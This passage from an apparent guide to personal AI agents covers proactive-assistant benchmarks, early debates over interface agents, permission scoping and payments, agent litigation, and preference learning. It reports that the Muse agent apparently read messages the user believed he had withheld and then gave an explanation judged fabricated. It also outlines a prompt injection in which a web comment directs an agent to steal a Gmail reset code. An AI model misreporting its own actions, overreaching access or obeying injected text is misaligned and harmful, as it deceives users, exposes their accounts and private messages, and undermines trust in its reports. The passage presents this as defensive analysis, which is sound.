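| GPT-5 | 28.1% | 70.2% | 37.4% | 57.3% | 17.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.5% | 71.2% | 35.1% | 59.4% | 11.9% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 20.5% | 63.7% | 18.5% | 35.0% | 6.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 23.0% | 58.4% | 10.0% | 23.8% | 1.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 14.2% | 17.6% | 3.0% | 7.7% | 0.7% |

A run succeeds only if the user's goal has been reached by the end, so an assistant can fail by never making the right proposal or by carrying out an accepted one incorrectly. The small Qwen model was much better at proposing useful tasks than at completing them. The simulated user accepted nearly two thirds of its proposals, but fewer than one in five of its runs succeeded.

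Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash succeeded equally often, but Gemini made proposals on 1.5 times as many turns, so it interrupts users more often for the same success rate.

The last two columns show that Claude's failures clustered in particular tasks. If Claude had the same independent 42% chance of success on every run, it would solve a task at least once in four runs about 89% of the time (1 − 0.58⁴) and all four times about 3% of the time (0.42⁴). The actual figures were 60.8% and 18.2%. Claude solved 26 tasks every time, 56 never, and 61 on some runs but not others. Trying again would not have helped much with the 56. The 61 are trickier for users, who might see Claude succeed once and wrongly conclude that it can do the task unsupervised.

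Some proposals came too early. The simulated user saw only the beginning of a new email, as on a real phone, while the assistant read all of it. If the assistant immediately offered to schedule a meeting mentioned in the email, the user sometimes ignored the offer and opened the email first. This happened with 18% of Claude's proposals, 23% of GPT-5's and 75% of Gemma's. The assistant would lose nothing by waiting until the user has read the email, and the user might then accept the same proposal.

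The figures depend heavily on which model plays the user. The main experiment used GPT-5-mini. In a smaller one with 50 tasks, Nathani and colleagues used Claude 4.5 Sonnet instead, which accepted proposals much less readily. When Claude was also the assistant, the acceptance rate for its proposals fell from 79.8% to 49.5%, and its success rate fell from 45.5% to 26.0%. Claude had the highest acceptance rate of the assistants whichever model played the user, but with Qwen as the user, Gemini 3 Flash had a higher success rate than Claude (44.5% against 36.5%). The ranking by success rate therefore changed, although Nathani and colleagues conclude that the order of the assistants stays the same. The simulation also doesn't account for fatigue, multitasking or differences in how readily people trust software.

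Newer models have replaced all of these, so the 42% figure does not measure what agents can do today. The newer models appear to have no published PARE scores. The closest recent evidence is HALO, a different test from October 2026. Its annotators judged single responses at particular moments, not whether the agent went on to finish the job. They accepted 72.9% of responses from the best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, and 69.8% from Claude Opus 5.5.

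Of the responses that the annotators rejected, 61.2% came too early or went too far. Gemini 3.1 Pro stepped in 29 percentage points more often than Gemini 3.8 Flash in the same situations, and its acceptance rate was 15 points lower. Between two Qwen models, however, the one that stepped in more often did better, because the other missed real needs or gave too little help.

### The debate between Shneiderman and Maes

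People argued about whether software should take the initiative long before it was good at it. Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland and Pattie Maes of MIT debated the question at two conferences in 1997. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts from the debates.

Shneiderman defended direct manipulation, a term he had coined in 1982 for interfaces in which people point at visible objects, see the effect at once and can reverse each small step. Dragging a file into a folder is one example. He showed a program that plotted about 4,700 young offenders by age and by how long they had waited for a decision on their treatment. Odd lines in the plot looked like a software fault but turned out to be groups of people arrested together in drug raids. Shneiderman doubted that anyone could program an agent to look for everything a person might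 notice in such a plot.

His main argument was about responsibility. People who can predict what a program will do learn to master it, feel that the finished work is theirs and can answer for the result. He pointed to cockpits and nuclear control rooms, where operators who are unsure what an automatic system will do tend to switch it off, even when it could help. In a short statement for *Intelligent Software Agents vs. User-Controlled Direct Manipulation* (Maes, Shneiderman and Miller, 1997), he also doubted that a computer could easily determine what its user intends.

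Maes replied that direct manipulation suited trained people working with orderly data. The web was messy and constantly changing, most of its users had no training, and they had more and more to keep track of. She argued that an overloaded person eventually has to delegate. Even a perfect interface for repairing her car's engine would not make her repair it: "I just don't want to bother with fixing cars." She accepted that she would never learn about engines, because she wanted to learn about other things. Kasbah, one of her group's systems, let people delegate a sale. A student could tell an agent to ask $12 for a CD, accept no less than $9 and take up to two months to sell it.

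Maes and Shneiderman agreed on more than the debate format suggested. Maes said that agents complement good interfaces and that users must be able to bypass the agents. Shneiderman accepted hidden adaptation as long as the visible behaviour stayed predictable, as when a car adjusts its engine while the driver presses the pedal.

They still differed over what a user gives up by delegating. Maes thought that people should take responsibility for their agents, as for any other software. Shneiderman thought that calling agents intelligent and autonomous made it too easy to blame the computer. A mishap at the second debate illustrated his point. A colleague borrowed Shneiderman's autofocus camera, which Maes had suggested was a kind of agent, to photograph the event. Almost none of the photographs were usable, because the camera had focused on a poster behind the speakers. Shneiderman blamed himself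 for not explaining the camera, the colleague for how he used it, and perhaps the maker for giving no warning. Ana, her agent's developer and the airline could share the blame for a wrong booking in much the same way.

Maes also limited her case to applications where mistakes do little harm, such as suggesting a dull web page, because she expected that agents would never be right every time. Her argument about overload applies fully to Muse, but her reassurance about mistakes does not, because Muse can make payments.

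### Microsoft's Office Assistant

In the same year, millions of people encountered anticipatory software in Microsoft's Office Assistant, an animated paper clip usually called Clippy. It watched what people did in programs such as Word and offered help before they asked. For example, it offered to help with a letter when someone seemed to be starting one.

Microsoft's page *The Lumiere Project* traces parts of the Assistant to prototypes that estimated a user's goals from a stream of actions and kept a lasting profile of the user's expertise. *Lumiere Project*, on Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz's website, adds that the prototypes also considered the state of the program and the words in the user's question. The product was cruder; Horvitz told Salon (1997) that it guessed what a user might be asking about from probabilities attached to keywords.

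The Assistant stayed in Office until 2006, and many people hated it. Baym, Shifman and colleagues (2019) write in *Intelligent Failures* that it fell critically short in its ability to assist. Its manner made things worse. Nass, a Stanford researcher who studied how people treat computers socially, judged the paper clip as one would judge a person and called it "utterly clueless", according to Science Focus' *We all hated Clippy the Microsoft Office assistant*. He recalls in *How I Made Clippy Lovable* that Microsoft asked him in 1998 to show that the design could be improved. Better prediction would have solved only part of the problem, because Swartz (2005), in *Why People Hate the Paperclip*, found that people's reactions could depend on what they called the helper, whether it appeared as a character, and whether it told jokes or observed ordinary manners.

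Of the complaints about the Assistant, today's agents best address the one about its limited ability. The Assistant offered advice on using Office, but the user still had to write the letter. Muse or a dot can write it, find the address and send it. A language model can also read the whole letter and the messages that led to it, whereas the Assistant relied on keywords.

These agents partly meet Shneiderman's demand for visible behaviour. Users can watch Muse's browser or open a dot's computer, and an agent built like the one in PARE has to describe its plan and get approval before changing anything. But seeing each step doesn't necessarily let a user predict the next one. The mixed results on 61 of Claude's tasks show the kind of unpredictability that leads operators to switch a system off.

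The complaint about interruptions has not been resolved. HALO's annotators mostly rejected help because it came too soon or went too far, which is close to what people disliked about the paper clip. A mistimed agent can also do more damage than the paper clip, whose offers users could dismiss with a click. An agent with permission to send mail may have written to someone before its user sees the problem.

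## Giving the agent access to accounts, credentials and money

A user can limit the harm an agent does by choosing carefully what it can access. An agent's delegated authority is what the user has authorised it to do, but its connections often allow much more. If Ana asks her agent to book one dinner and gives it her mailbox password, she has authorised only the booking, but the agent can also read years of her correspondence and write to anyone in her name.

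Setting up access takes five steps: listing what the task needs, choosing a connection, setting its scope, setting an expiry, and deciding how the agent pays. This time, Ana wants her agent to book dinner on Saturday for herself, Joana and two other friends, for at most €50 a head. She expects the restaurant to charge a deposit of €20 a head.

### List what the task needs

To make the booking, the agent needs the date, the time, the number of guests, their diets, Ana's name and phone number, and a way to pay €80. Ana can type nearly all of this in one message. Her mailbox would help only if she had forgotten that Joana doesn't eat meat, and her calendar only if she were unsure about Saturday.

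It helps to write this list before opening the agent's settings, which show everything the agent could connect to. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent*, for a product the company has since retired, advised users to enable only the apps a task needed. It also warned against prompts like "Check my email and handle everything." A user can't tell which permissions are unnecessary for a request that vague.

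Ana can enforce the €80 deposit limit through the card she gives the agent, but not the €50 limit, because she pays for the food at the restaurant. The agent could keep to the deposit limit and still book a place where dinner costs €120 per person.

### Choose the connection

The safest way to connect an agent to an account is usually a delegated access token, a string of characters that a service issues to one program for one user. Most large services issue tokens under a standard called OAuth, whose main version dates from 2012. When Ana clicks "connect calendar", her browser opens the calendar company's login page, so the agent never receives her password. The company shows her the permissions the agent has requested, called scopes. If she agrees, it sends the harness a short-lived code, which the harness exchanges for the token. The harness attaches the token to each request, and the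 calendar service rejects any request outside the scopes.

Where a site has no such channel, the agent logs in through a browser. ChatGPT agent handed its browser to the user to log in and, according to OpenAI, took no screenshots while the user typed. The site then saved a cookie in the browser, a small file that keeps it logged in, so the agent could continue using the account. Cookies lasted between sessions, so the agent could return without asking for the password again.

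The user can also share the password itself by typing it into the chat or saving it in the harness. The agent can then log in again even after the user has closed every session.

| | Delegated token | Browser login by the user | Shared password |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the service see? | Which program is calling, and for which user | A session in the user's account, perhaps from an unfamiliar computer | What looks like an ordinary login by the user |
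| What can the user limit at the service? | Whatever the service's scopes distinguish | Usually nothing | Usually nothing |
| How does the user end access? | By removing that program in the account settings | By signing out of that session | By changing the password and closing open sessions |

A token can still be riskier than a browser login. A token that covers a whole mailbox, for example, exposes far more than a login to a site that holds only Ana's restaurant bookings.

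### Set the scope

Services divide read and write access differently. Google Calendar has a scope that shows when the user is free or busy and nothing else. Gmail has one scope for reading messages and another that allows sending but not reading. It has none for drafts alone, because the scope that lets a program write drafts also lets it send them. So a user who wants an agent only to draft replies has to rely on the harness to block sending.

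Either the service or the harness can enforce a limit on the agent's access. A limit enforced by the service holds even when the harness has a bug or the model misreads an instruction. A limit in the harness depends on the harness working properly, but it can be much more specific. Few services offer a scope as narrow as "one booking on Saturday". In Muse, for example, Axios reported that users can restrict a permission to one task, service, transaction or period of time.

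Even read access to a user's email can let an attacker take over other accounts, because many sites send password reset codes by email. OpenAI gives an example similar to Ana's errand, in which an agent with access to the user's calendar and email is looking for a restaurant for a group. The agent opens a web page where an attacker has posted a comment with instructions to fetch a reset code from Gmail and send it to the attacker's site. This attack is called prompt injection, and it works when the model wrongly treats text in its input as an instruction.

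Under Meta's guideline, the Agents Rule of Two, an agent should have at most two of these three powers in one session unless a person supervises it: processing input from untrusted sources, reaching private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating externally. An agent that reads and sends email has all three, because anybody can write to its user. Ana's dinner agent needs the first to read strangers' web pages and the third to make a booking, so the best thing to leave out is access to her mailbox.

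Even limiting which services an agent can use doesn't control what it writes there. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Meta’s Muse AI surprises users — but not in a good way* reports a complaint from a man who asked Muse to sell a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. By his account, Muse agreed to a bad price and gave the buyer his home address. The buyer drove half an hour and left angry because Muse hadn't told the seller that anyone had come. Restricting Muse to fewer services would not have prevented this, because it had to message buyers to sell the keyboard.

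### Set an expiry

Ana's agent needs access to the booking site until it gets a confirmation, and perhaps until Saturday in case somebody cancels. If the permission has no end date, the agent will still have access after she has forgotten granting it.

An agent's access doesn't always end when its token expires. Google's access tokens typically last an hour, but a service often also issues a longer-lived token, which the harness uses to get new access tokens. The agent can therefore keep its access for months. Ana needs an end date for the permission itself. If neither the agent nor the service offers one, she can set a reminder to remove the connection.

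When an agent's permission to read an account expires, it can't read anything new, but any copies it has already saved remain. Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* noted that ChatGPT, with its memory feature on, might store some of what it read through connectors, and objected that OpenAI left users to weigh such risks. A user who removes an agent's access to a mailbox should therefore also check the agent's memory.

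### Decide how the agent logs in and pays

Anything in a model's input can turn up in its output, so a password or card number is safest if the model never receives it. Muse keeps credentials in secure storage on the user's own virtual machine. According to Meta, Muse can use them without seeing them, including passwords that the user types into its browser. The Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi reports that surrogate tokens replace the real credentials. In such a design, the model requests a login and handles only a placeholder, while other software supplies the real password to the site.

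This keeps the model from revealing the password, but after the login, a model compromised by a prompt injection can still do anything the site allows. The isolation also doesn't necessarily shut out the company that runs the machine. Meta plans a version for late 2026 that encrypts the whole virtual machine with a key only the user holds, so that Meta cannot read it.

The simplest way for an agent to pay is with the user's ordinary card, saved in the shop's account. The card may have no spending limit except the bank's, and the agent can use it again later. Muse can instead pay through Link's wallet for agents, which generates a card number that works once and hides the real one. If someone steals that number from the shop after the purchase, they can't reuse it. But a one-time number doesn't stop the agent from buying the wrong thing, and it limits the amount only if the issuer also sets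 a cap.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025, adds proof of what the user agreed to. Its central element is the mandate, a digitally signed record. The user's device computes the signature from the record and a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If someone changes the amount from €80 to €180, the check fails.

The protocol began with three kinds of mandate. If Ana is present, the shop prepares a cart mandate with the exact items and price, and she signs it. If she will be away, she signs an intent mandate in advance, with conditions such as "a table for four on Saturday, deposit up to €80, valid until Friday night". The bank or card network then receives a payment mandate, which records that an agent took part and whether Ana was present.

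These records would help in a dispute. If the agent pays a €180 deposit, Ana can show that she authorised only €80. If she asked for "somewhere quiet" and the restaurant is noisy, the signature doesn't help her, because no payment system can check that condition. The protocol also works only where the shop, the wallet and the payment company all support it.

### Prove whom the agent acts for

A restaurant that receives a booking from software may want to know whether a real customer is behind it. A browser login is weak evidence of this, since the session looks much the same whether Ana, her agent or a thief is using it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for the service to check.

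One proposed design extends OAuth and OpenID Connect, the standards behind buttons such as "sign in with Google". It uses three credentials. The first identifies the user, and the second identifies the agent and describes its properties and limits. The third, a delegation token, links the two and specifies what the user has authorised and for how long. A booking site, for example, would verify the signatures, compare the agent's request with the stated limits, and keep a record in case of a dispute.

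People rarely think in scopes, so South and colleagues also suggest translating plain-language instructions into access rules. "Book dinner but don't spend more than €80" would become a list of permitted sites and a maximum payment, which software can enforce without interpreting the sentence again. A model may mistranslate the sentence, but checking a short list of rules before the agent starts is easier for Ana than watching every click.

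The paper proposes a design but reports no results from services that use it. The design's main practical difficulty is that identification helps services block agents as much as it helps them admit agents. A developer whose agent will be blocked once identified has a reason not to adopt the scheme.

### The dinner, from broad access to the least that suffices

Ana could give the agent everything it might conceivably use, or cut its access back in stages.

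| | Broad access | Narrower access | Least access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail | Password to the whole mailbox | Token for reading, until Sunday | None, since Ana types in the diets |
| Calendar | Read and change every calendar | Read and change events, until Sunday | Free and busy times only, until the booking |
| Booking site | Saved password | Login by Ana, open until Sunday | Login by Ana, closed after the confirmation |
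| Payment | Her usual card | Her usual card, with her approval | One-time card with a cap of €80 |
| Plausible worst case | Loss of several accounts and a large sum | Leaked mail or a wrong calendar entry | A wrong booking and the loss of €80 |

In the last column, Ana writes: "Four people, Saturday at eight, one vegetarian, at most €50 each." The agent checks that she is free, compares menus, reserves the table and pays the deposit. She adds the dinner to her calendar herself. If she knows she is free on Saturday, the agent doesn't need access to her calendar.

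She gives up some convenience, because the agent will not find out if Joana emails on Friday to say she can't come. A one-time card may also not work if the restaurant wants to keep a card on file to charge guests who don't turn up.

The minimum access an agent needs depends on the job. To arrange a single dinner, Ana can give the agent the facts herself. An agent that is supposed to notice a cancelled flight while she is at dinner needs standing permission to read her mail, because she can't tell it about an email she hasn't seen. Work the agent does unprompted therefore tends to require broader and longer access than work the user requests. Ana can still set access separately for each kind of work, giving the agent permanent read access to her mail to watch for flight changes and a temporary login and card for each purchase.

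### What Muse could read on a writer's Mac

In September 2026, Jason Aten, a columnist for the business magazine *Inc.*, reported that Muse had read his private messages, although he remembered explicitly choosing not to give it access to them. TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer’s private messages without permission* quotes his account. Aten had been discussing the new iPhones with his podcast co-host. Moments later, Muse sent a notification suggesting that the conversation would make a good column and flagged a message from his editor about Monday's deadline.

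Meta's Andy Stone pointed to the permissions Muse needs to read Apple's Messages app. Heer (2026) explains in *Apple Says It Will Further Lock Down MacOS* that there are two. One is Full Disk Access, a Mac setting that gives an app access to nearly all of a user's files. The other, according to Stone, is Muse's own Messages connector. Aten replied that he had declined the connector but later found it switched on in Muse's settings. Heer took a follow-up article to suggest that Aten had turned Full Disk Access on and then off again, though Aten didn't say so outright.

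Two developers tested whether Muse could have accessed Messages without the Mac's Full Disk Access permission. Reece (2026), in *Muse privacy and trust*, added code to his own Mac app to open the Messages database, and macOS blocked it. He then tried to go through Terminal, another app that can have Full Disk Access, and macOS asked him to confirm. Jeff Johnson recorded Muse's first launch on a clean virtual Mac. Tsai (2026), in *Unspecified Full Disk Access Screw Tightening*, quotes his finding that an app can only open the settings page where the user must grant the permission by hand.

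Aten therefore almost certainly granted Full Disk Access at some point, perhaps without realising what it covered. Nobody has established why the connector was on. If Muse did read messages after he withdrew the Mac permission, it may have used a copy it had already uploaded, but that would not explain access to newer messages. Muse's answer to Aten was that it had read his notifications, which Reece concludes was fabricated. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is generated text and can be false, so a user who wants to know what an agent accessed has to check the permissions and logs.

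The confusion comes partly from the Mac permission. Tsai, who develops Mac software, complains that an app that needs only mail must request access that also covers messages and browsing history. Users can't see what the app does with that access. Someone who turns on the permission so that an agent can find a document also removes the operating system's protection from their messages. After that, only the agent's own switch keeps it out of them, and Aten says his was no longer set the way he had left it.

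Muse is not the only agent that asks for Full Disk Access. Fortune (2026) reported that ChatGPT's plugin for Apple Messages requires it too, along with two other Mac permissions. OpenAI says that installing the plugin doesn't by itself make ChatGPT start reading conversations. A critic told Fortune that the people he writes to would never know that a third party had access to the app. Ana can consent to an agent reading her own messages, but she can't consent for the people she writes to.

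Apple announced in early October that it would require "very explicit user action" before an app gets Full Disk Access. KBY Technologies' *Signal Blocks OS AI Agents; macOS 27.3 Full Disk Access Changes* reports that by November a test version of macOS 27.3 had made the permission harder to grant. This may prevent some accidental grants. But Tsai argues that people who install Muse often want it to search their mail, and with a sterner warning they must still choose between sharing everything and sharing nothing. A separate permission for each kind of data would serve them better.

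### Services that refuse agents

Even if a user sets up access carefully, the service may not accept agents. Axios reported that Resy has threatened to delete accounts that agents use to book, which would penalize the diner rather than the agent's developer. If Ana's agent books through Resy, she risks losing her account and perhaps the reservations in it. The policy as reported makes no exception for someone who wants one table and intends to turn up, though restaurants have reason to worry about software that tries for scarce tables all day.

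Signal, the encrypted messaging app, now blocks screenshots by default so that the AI assistants built into phones can't read its chats, KBY Technologies reports. Signal says it can't do the same on the Mac.

In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser has an assistant that can log in to a customer's Amazon account, look at products and start purchases. Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), Amazon alleged that Perplexity had disguised Comet as a human user to get past technical barriers. Perplexity replied that Amazon was trying to suppress a rival product that undermines its advertising and upselling.

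The legal question is whether the customer's permission is enough. Amazon argues that Perplexity also needs Amazon's permission, because the accounts are on Amazon's computers. It had a strong precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). In that case the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that users' consent no longer protected a company once Facebook had told it to stay out. Judge Maxine Chesney followed that ruling on 9 March 2026 and barred Comet from customers' password-protected Amazon accounts while the suit continued.

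The other view is that Comet is a tool, so the customer using it is the one visiting Amazon. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute supported Perplexity in the ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026). On 4 August the Ninth Circuit lifted the ban. It found that it was "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers", not Perplexity, as Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains. The court also thought that a ban would "impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

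The court's reasoning drew on how Comet works. The assistant takes screenshots on the customer's computer, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to go next. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes the court as saying that the assistant "cannot operate wholly independently". Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) stresses that the decision was the first on this question and applies to the facts presented. Another court could see the role of Muse's browser differently, because it runs on Meta's computers and can work while the user is asleep.

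Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. On 10 September the court left its ruling in place, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported. The suit continues in the lower court. Amazon has since filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of making a claim to the appeals court that its own servers contradicted, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. By 21 September Amazon had also blocked Muse from its store.

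As that block shows, the August ruling does little for the user in practice. The ruling makes it less likely that an agent's developer has broken the hacking laws by entering an account at the customer's request, but it doesn't oblige a shop to serve the agent or stop a service from closing an account under its own terms. If the law treats the user as the visitor, the user may also be the one who has broken those terms. Ana should therefore read a site's policy on automated access before connecting her agent. If the restaurant takes bookings only through Resy, the agent can check the menu on the restaurant's own website, and Ana can reserve the table herself.

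## Teaching the agent a user's preferences and keeping them correct

Once Ana's agent can log in to the airline's site, it can book any free seat on the plane. It picks one based on its preference profile, the stored record of what she wants. The agent inferred from her earlier trips that she likes aisle seats, but she never told it so. The inference could be wrong even if the agent recorded every trip correctly.

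### Four kinds of evidence

A direct statement is usually the best evidence of what a user wants, though people leave things out. If Ana says "I like aisle seats", she may not be thinking of overnight flights, or of an airline that charges €40 for one. Meta advertises that Muse can act on details mentioned only once, and can remember friends' dietary restrictions before it sends dinner invitations. That would save Ana from repeating herself, but it could also add a joke, a passing mood, or a remark she didn't expect anyone to act on to her profile.

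A correction shows that one result was wrong but seldom shows why. If Ana changes the aisle seat the agent booked to a window seat, the agent can't tell whether she wanted to sleep, see the Alps or get away from a neighbour. It can ask her, preferably while she still remembers the reason.

Observed behaviour is the most plentiful evidence of a user's preferences and the hardest to interpret, because people can choose only from the options they have. Suppose Ana takes the 6:30 a.m. flight to Madrid every month because her employer pays only for the cheapest ticket. After twelve bookings, an agent could predict the next one correctly but still wrongly assume that she prefers early flights. People also want to break some of their habits, such as ordering a takeaway whenever they work late.

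Receipts, bookings and calendar entries from connected services are good evidence of what happened and when, but not of whose wishes they reflect. If Ana has a receipt for a child's bicycle, she may have a child, or she may just have bought her niece a birthday present.

When Jiang and colleagues built PersonaMem-v3, a benchmark for personal agents, they had to decide how much behaviour is enough to show a preference. Their data was more than a million social media events, over 4,000 per user in 30 days. Nearly 64% were skips. A person may skip a post out of dislike or because they are busy, so the researchers ignored skips unless many similar ones came close together. They counted explicit acts, such as likes, as one point each and implicit ones, such as watching a video to the end, as half a point. A lasting preference needed 20 points of explicit evidence or 50 points of implicit evidence,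 which is 100 implicit acts. A short-term interest needed only three points.

If Ana flies ten times a year, her agent would need two years to collect 20 explicit seat choices. Until then, it has to act on weaker evidence or ask her.

A profile should also cover how Ana wants the agent itself to behave. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (Xuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sorts such preferences into timing, priorities, autonomy, communication style and adaptation to the situation. One user may want news of deliveries only after 6 p.m. on weekdays, and another may want brief answers without explanations. It is better for users to state these preferences than for the agent to infer them from dismissed notifications, because a dismissal could be a complaint about any of the five.

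### Pattie Maes's learning agents

In the early 1990s, when Pattie Maes's group built its learning agents, users could write their own rules for sorting mail, but they had to notice when a rule would help and keep the rules up to date. Experts could also build knowledge into the software, but that knowledge did not adapt to individual users. Maes and Kozierok (1993) proposed in *Learning Interface Agents* that the agent learn by watching the user instead. They expected this to work only where people's actions are repetitive and differ from one person to the next.

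Their mail agent stored each situation together with what the user did. It described a situation by features such as the sender, the recipients and the words in the subject line. When a new message arrived, the agent calculated its distance from each stored situation, giving more weight to features that had predicted the user's actions well. It then took the closest few situations, for example five, and scored each possible action by adding up 1 ÷ distance over those in which the user had taken that action.

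Fleming and Cohen (1998), in *Interactive Interface Agents as Recommender Systems*, work through a hard case. A user files mail from David in one folder and mail about a hockey pool in another, and then David writes about the hockey pool. The four closest stored messages give these scores:

David folder: 1/0.8714 + 1/0.8892 = 2.27

Hockey folder: 1/0.9086 + 1/0.9090 = 2.20

The David folder wins, but barely, so the agent also calculates its confidence:

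confidence = (1 − (d₁/n₁) ÷ (d₂/n₂)) × share of the examined cases that are close

Here d₁ is the distance to the nearest case with the winning action, and n₁ is the number of close cases with that action. For the other actions, d₂ and n₂ are the corresponding distance and count. If all four messages count as close, the confidence is 1 − 0.8714/0.9086, or about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The user sets two confidence thresholds for each kind of action. If the agent's confidence is above the "tell-me" threshold, it suggests the action. If its confidence is above the higher "do-it" threshold, it acts without asking and lists the action in a report that the user can read at any time. Maes and Kozierok suggest a higher do-it threshold for actions that are hard to reverse. Since confidence can't exceed 1, a do-it threshold of 1 would stop the agent from ever taking that kind of action without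 asking.

The agents also learned from feedback. If the user ignored a suggestion and did something else, or read the report and objected to an entry, the agent could store the right action as a new example. Users could also train an agent with hypothetical cases. For example, a user who wanted all of one person's mail filed together created an imaginary message with only the sender filled in and dragged it to the folder.

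By 1994, when Maes published "Agents that Reduce Work and Information Overload", other people's agents had become a fourth source, according to *Agents*, Brandeis University's lecture notes on the article. Fleming and Cohen write that when an agent's own confidence was below the tell-me threshold, it consulted the other agents and then applied the same two thresholds to the new result. Agents also learned which other agents were good sources on which subjects, MIT News reported in 1995 in *Software agents can smooth users' interactions with computers*.

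Maes and Kozierok tested seven calendar agents with simulated users on several months' worth of meeting problems. All seven learned to make mostly correct predictions, with high confidence in most of the correct ones and low confidence in almost all the wrong ones. Tests with real users had only begun, and the researchers expected real people's inconsistencies to slow the learning. The method had another advantage over today's language models, because the agent could accurately explain a suggestion by showing the past cases that had produced it.

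Fleming and Cohen objected that in a case like David's message, the agent would do nothing and leave the user to notice. In their design, the agent shows the user both folders with the evidence for each and asks the user to choose. If the user picks the hockey folder, the agent proposes a narrow rule for hockey messages from David and a general one for all hockey messages, and the user can accept, edit or reject them. A third threshold, for "bother", limits how often the agent interrupts. It puts less urgent questions in a box that the user can open when convenient.

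### What current agents store

Current agents mostly keep preferences as text. The simplest form is a note about the user, which the model rewrites as new information comes in and the harness adds to the model's input. Another form is a collection of short, dated facts. The harness retrieves the ones closest in meaning to the current task. An agent can also search the original messages and bookings for each task. A structured profile splits an entry into fields, such as the preference, the conditions under which it applies, its source and its expiry date. Ordinary code can then apply an "aisle" preference to a seat map without a model interpreting a sentence.

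PersonaMem-v3 compares several of these methods. To protect privacy, the data behind it pool groups of about ten real people with similar interests and draw synthetic users from each group. For 200 such users, Jiang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 add personalities, messages, chatbot conversations and calendars across six platforms. Each test question has a date, and the agent can see only what happened before it. Language models judged most of the answers. These are the results for GPT-5.5:

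| Source of the model's information | Overall score | Tokens per question | Finding an old item from a vague description | Handling changed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entire history | 53.4% | 417,200 | 48.8% | 73.1% |
| Running note | 49.4% | 5,300 | 6.2% | 79.7% |
| Retrieved facts | 48.8% | 3,600 | 25.7% | 56.9% |
| Search through the files | 53.2% | 131,600 | 55.6% | 67.9% |

The running note used about one-eightieth as many tokens as the full history and handled changed preferences best, but it lost almost all exact details. (The figure for searching excludes the text the search returned.) A designer can combine the methods, using a note for lasting tastes and a search for particulars such as last year's hotel.

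Rewriting the note also loses information. At each update, the model dropped or reworded about 14% of the note's lines, and at the standard size 83% of the facts remained in some form. Losing a fact such as an allergy could have serious consequences, so it would be safer to keep facts of that kind in a separate list that only the user can change.

### From a screenshot to a belief about the user

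*Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a general user model, or GUM, which builds a profile of the user from what appears on their screen. When the user types or clicks, the software takes a screenshot, and a model that can read images turns it into text. A language model then proposes statements about the user, each with a confidence score, the reasoning and observations behind it, and a decay score for how soon it will go out of date.

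If a friend's wedding invitation appears on the user's screen, the system gives "User is invited to a friend's wedding" a confidence of 1.0, because the invitation shows it directly. "User needs to buy or rent a suit" gets only 0.4, because nobody has mentioned a suit. The system then retrieves related statements, such as that the user owns no formal clothes and has to watch spending, and the model revises them using the new evidence. A separate decay score reflects how long a statement is expected to last, so "is a Ph.D. student" gets 1.0 and "is debugging a memory leak" gets 0.6.

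Maes's agents calculated confidence from past cases with a formula, but in a GUM the language model generates the confidence score, so one has to check whether higher scores go with greater accuracy. Shaikh and colleagues had 18 people judge statements drawn from their own email. Overall, 76% of the statements were accurate, as were all of those with the highest confidence. An agent that treated every statement as fact would be wrong about a quarter of the time, but it could rely on the most confident ones. Five people also used Gumbo, an assistant built on a GUM, for five days, and two asked to keep it.

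A user who dislikes one of Gumbo's suggestions can press a thumbs-down button. The software turns this into another observation, and the model determines how much weight to give it. Users can also edit, delete or add statements on a page that lists them. Editing is a more reliable way to fix a plain error, since the model might infer the wrong thing from a thumbs-down.

### Separating habits from routines

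A preference can help an agent carry out a request, but it may not justify an unprompted offer. If Ana always buys from the same shopping app, her agent should use that app when she asks for coffee, but shouldn't offer her coffee all day. *PersonalAlign* (Lyu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates one-off acts, preferences and routines in 20,000 records of phone use from 91 people over two months. Routines are actions, such as setting an alarm, that recur in similar circumstances. Some people had no clear routines.

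The HIM-Agent system updates its memory every day. It compares the wording of each request and the sequence of taps with earlier records, groups similar records, and uses the most typical one to represent each group. Each group becomes a stored preference, but it counts as a routine only if it also recurs often, at consistent times and in consistent situations.

Lyu and colleagues tested the preferences by removing personal details from requests, so the agent had to work out which app or product the user meant. They scored the agent's steps and penalised early mistakes more, because opening the wrong app spoils the later steps. The model Qwen3-VL scored 52.9 with complete requests and 26.6 with vague ones. HIM-Agent's memory raised the score on vague requests to 42.3, recovering about 60% of the loss. Giving the model the user's most recent records instead raised it to 33.2.

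Routines were harder. In 100 situations where the user needed no help, GPT-5.1 still offered it 62% of the time with recent records and 49% of the time with HIM-Agent's memory. When the researchers removed the filter for routines and kept every group, false alarms rose to nearly 70%. A new user has no history to learn from, so the method can do little in the first weeks.

### One seat preference over a year

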